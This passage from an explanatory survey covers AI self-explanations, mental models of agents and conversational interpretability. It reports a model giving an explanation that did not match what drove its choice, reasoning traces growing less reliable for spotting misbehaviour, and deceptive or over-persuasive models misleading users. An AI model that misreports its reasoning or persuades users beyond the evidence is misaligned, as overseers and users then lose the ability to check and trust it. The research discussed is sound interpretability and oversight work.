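| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
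| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was consistently better than one from another capable model that saw only the case and the answer, which suggests that it contains some information about the model that an outsider lacks. But the outsider's explanation produced 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of the benefit came from reasons that didn't require that information.

Some explanations misled the people or models predicting from them. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model being explained, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a vehicle continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation gave a principle of not taking active measures as the reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The average gain from explanations was lowest on moral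 dilemmas, at 6%, compared with 43% on predicting diabetes.

It is unclear whether larger models give more faithful explanations. Mayne and colleagues found that faithfulness improved with size among smaller models but showed no clear trend among the leading commercial ones. They cite conflicting studies from 2025. Siegel and colleagues found that larger models were more faithful, while Matton and colleagues found the reverse.

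People may benefit less than these results suggest. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance.

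Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also answered the follow-up question. Other explanations misled people who had been right at first. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, whose accuracy rose by about 15 and 30 percentage points on average, far more than people's did. On the questions that people had answered, a language model made the same prediction as a person only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another on similar questions, but their participants had to pass an exam and follow strict rules about what an explanation implied. Ordinary users have no such rules,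 so results like Mayne and colleagues' still need to be tested on people.

Developers also use chains of thought to look for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is less reliable for this purpose than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning, so the results do not settle how far to trust such reasoning.

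### Mental models of agents

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software carries out the model's requests, such as opening a file or searching the web, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again. A user therefore has to anticipate a series of actions. If she had an independent 95% chance of predicting each action correctly, she would have only about a 36% chance of predicting all of the first 20 (0.95²⁰). She can be satisfied with the result without foreseeing every step, but she needs to anticipate actions she cannot undo.

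Sanchez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore. The mistake would be natural, because the list does keep files out of version control and the programmer assumes that it works the same way for the agent. The agent might complete the task perfectly and still expose confidential data, so she would have no wrong answer to catch.

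Explaining the network's reasoning would not correct this belief, because the permissions set by the surrounding software determine what the agent can read. People wrote that software, and unlike the network, it has a conceptual model in Norman's sense, which its engineers can describe in full. A clear manual, or a display that lists each file as the agent opens it, could give the programmer the information she needs.

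Users can also misunderstand what a language model remembers. Lin distinguishes three places where it can hold information: the learned numbers, the text it is currently processing, and external storage such as files and logs. If a user tells an assistant her address, the address becomes part of the text the network processes during that conversation. Afterwards, the product may save it and insert it into later conversations. It can affect the learned numbers only if the company uses the conversation to train a model. The belief that an assistant remembers everything and the belief that it remembers nothing could therefore both be wrong about the same product. Lin cites studies in which users misunderstood what such products store, and others in which they confused generating an answer with searching for one.

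An agent's choice among its permitted actions remains opaque. Research on what users expect agents to do is recent. Sanchez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brachman and colleagues of what users know and want to know about an agentic chatbot, and a 2026 study by Petridis and colleagues of how people brief an AI on long pieces of work, compared with how they brief a person. They class both among studies that question people directly, in interviews or in writing. Such questions could uncover the programmer's belief about .gitignore, but only a prediction test would show how well she can anticipate the agent.

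### Learning about a model by talking to it

Language models might also teach users how the models work. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should do this over a long conversation, keeping track of what the user knows and where she is confused, and offering explanations without waiting for her to ask. "Agentic" here means that the model takes the initiative, and the proposal covers chatbots as well as agents.

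The proposal builds on work that used concept vectors to teach grandmasters, who could learn only from puzzles and AlphaZero's moves. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then choose puzzles just beyond her ability and answer her questions about them. Where no human word fits an idea, researchers could add a new one to the model's vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues have tried this with language models, for example by adding a word for what the model treats as a good answer.

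Unlike a saliency map, a conversation can also adapt to the user. The loan officer who thinks her system refuses everyone with a missed payment could say so, and the system could cite a high earner whose loan it approved despite one.

But Kim and colleagues give only hypothetical examples, and the method would be hard to test. Every conversation would differ, and the user's replies are part of the method, so researchers could not easily repeat an experiment or isolate what had helped. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people for some tests, while still checking whether real users do better at practical tasks such as debugging. Hong and Roth's results are a reason to be cautious about such substitutes.

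A more serious objection is that a persuasive model can mislead the people it teaches. Kim and colleagues accept that their method depends on the model being cooperative. They think that examining a network's internals may be better where safety is at stake and the model might be deceptive. They also suggest combining the two, by having researchers alter parts of the network while the model explains what has changed. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence the researchers could see for themselves.

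A model can mislead people without being deceptive, though. Nothing suggests that GPT-4's explanation about pork in Casablanca was meant to deceive anyone. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants were more confident when explanations were longer, and in Hong and Roth's, participants became much more confident but hardly any better at predicting. A long, friendly conversation could have the same effect, and developers who trained a model on users' ratings of its teaching could reward it for being convincing.

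Users can check a model's explanation by asking it another question. Someone who has read the explanation about Casablanca can ask about pork belly and see whether the answer fits. A new conversation is better for this, because in the old one the explanation is part of the text the model processes and may influence its answer. If she writes down her prediction first, this becomes a simulation test, and the result may correct her confidence, as it did for the people who predicted loan risks.

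A programmer can check what an agent does as well as what it writes. For example, she could list a file of invented data in .gitignore, ask the agent whether it can read the file, and then let it work on a copy of the project while software logs every file it opens.
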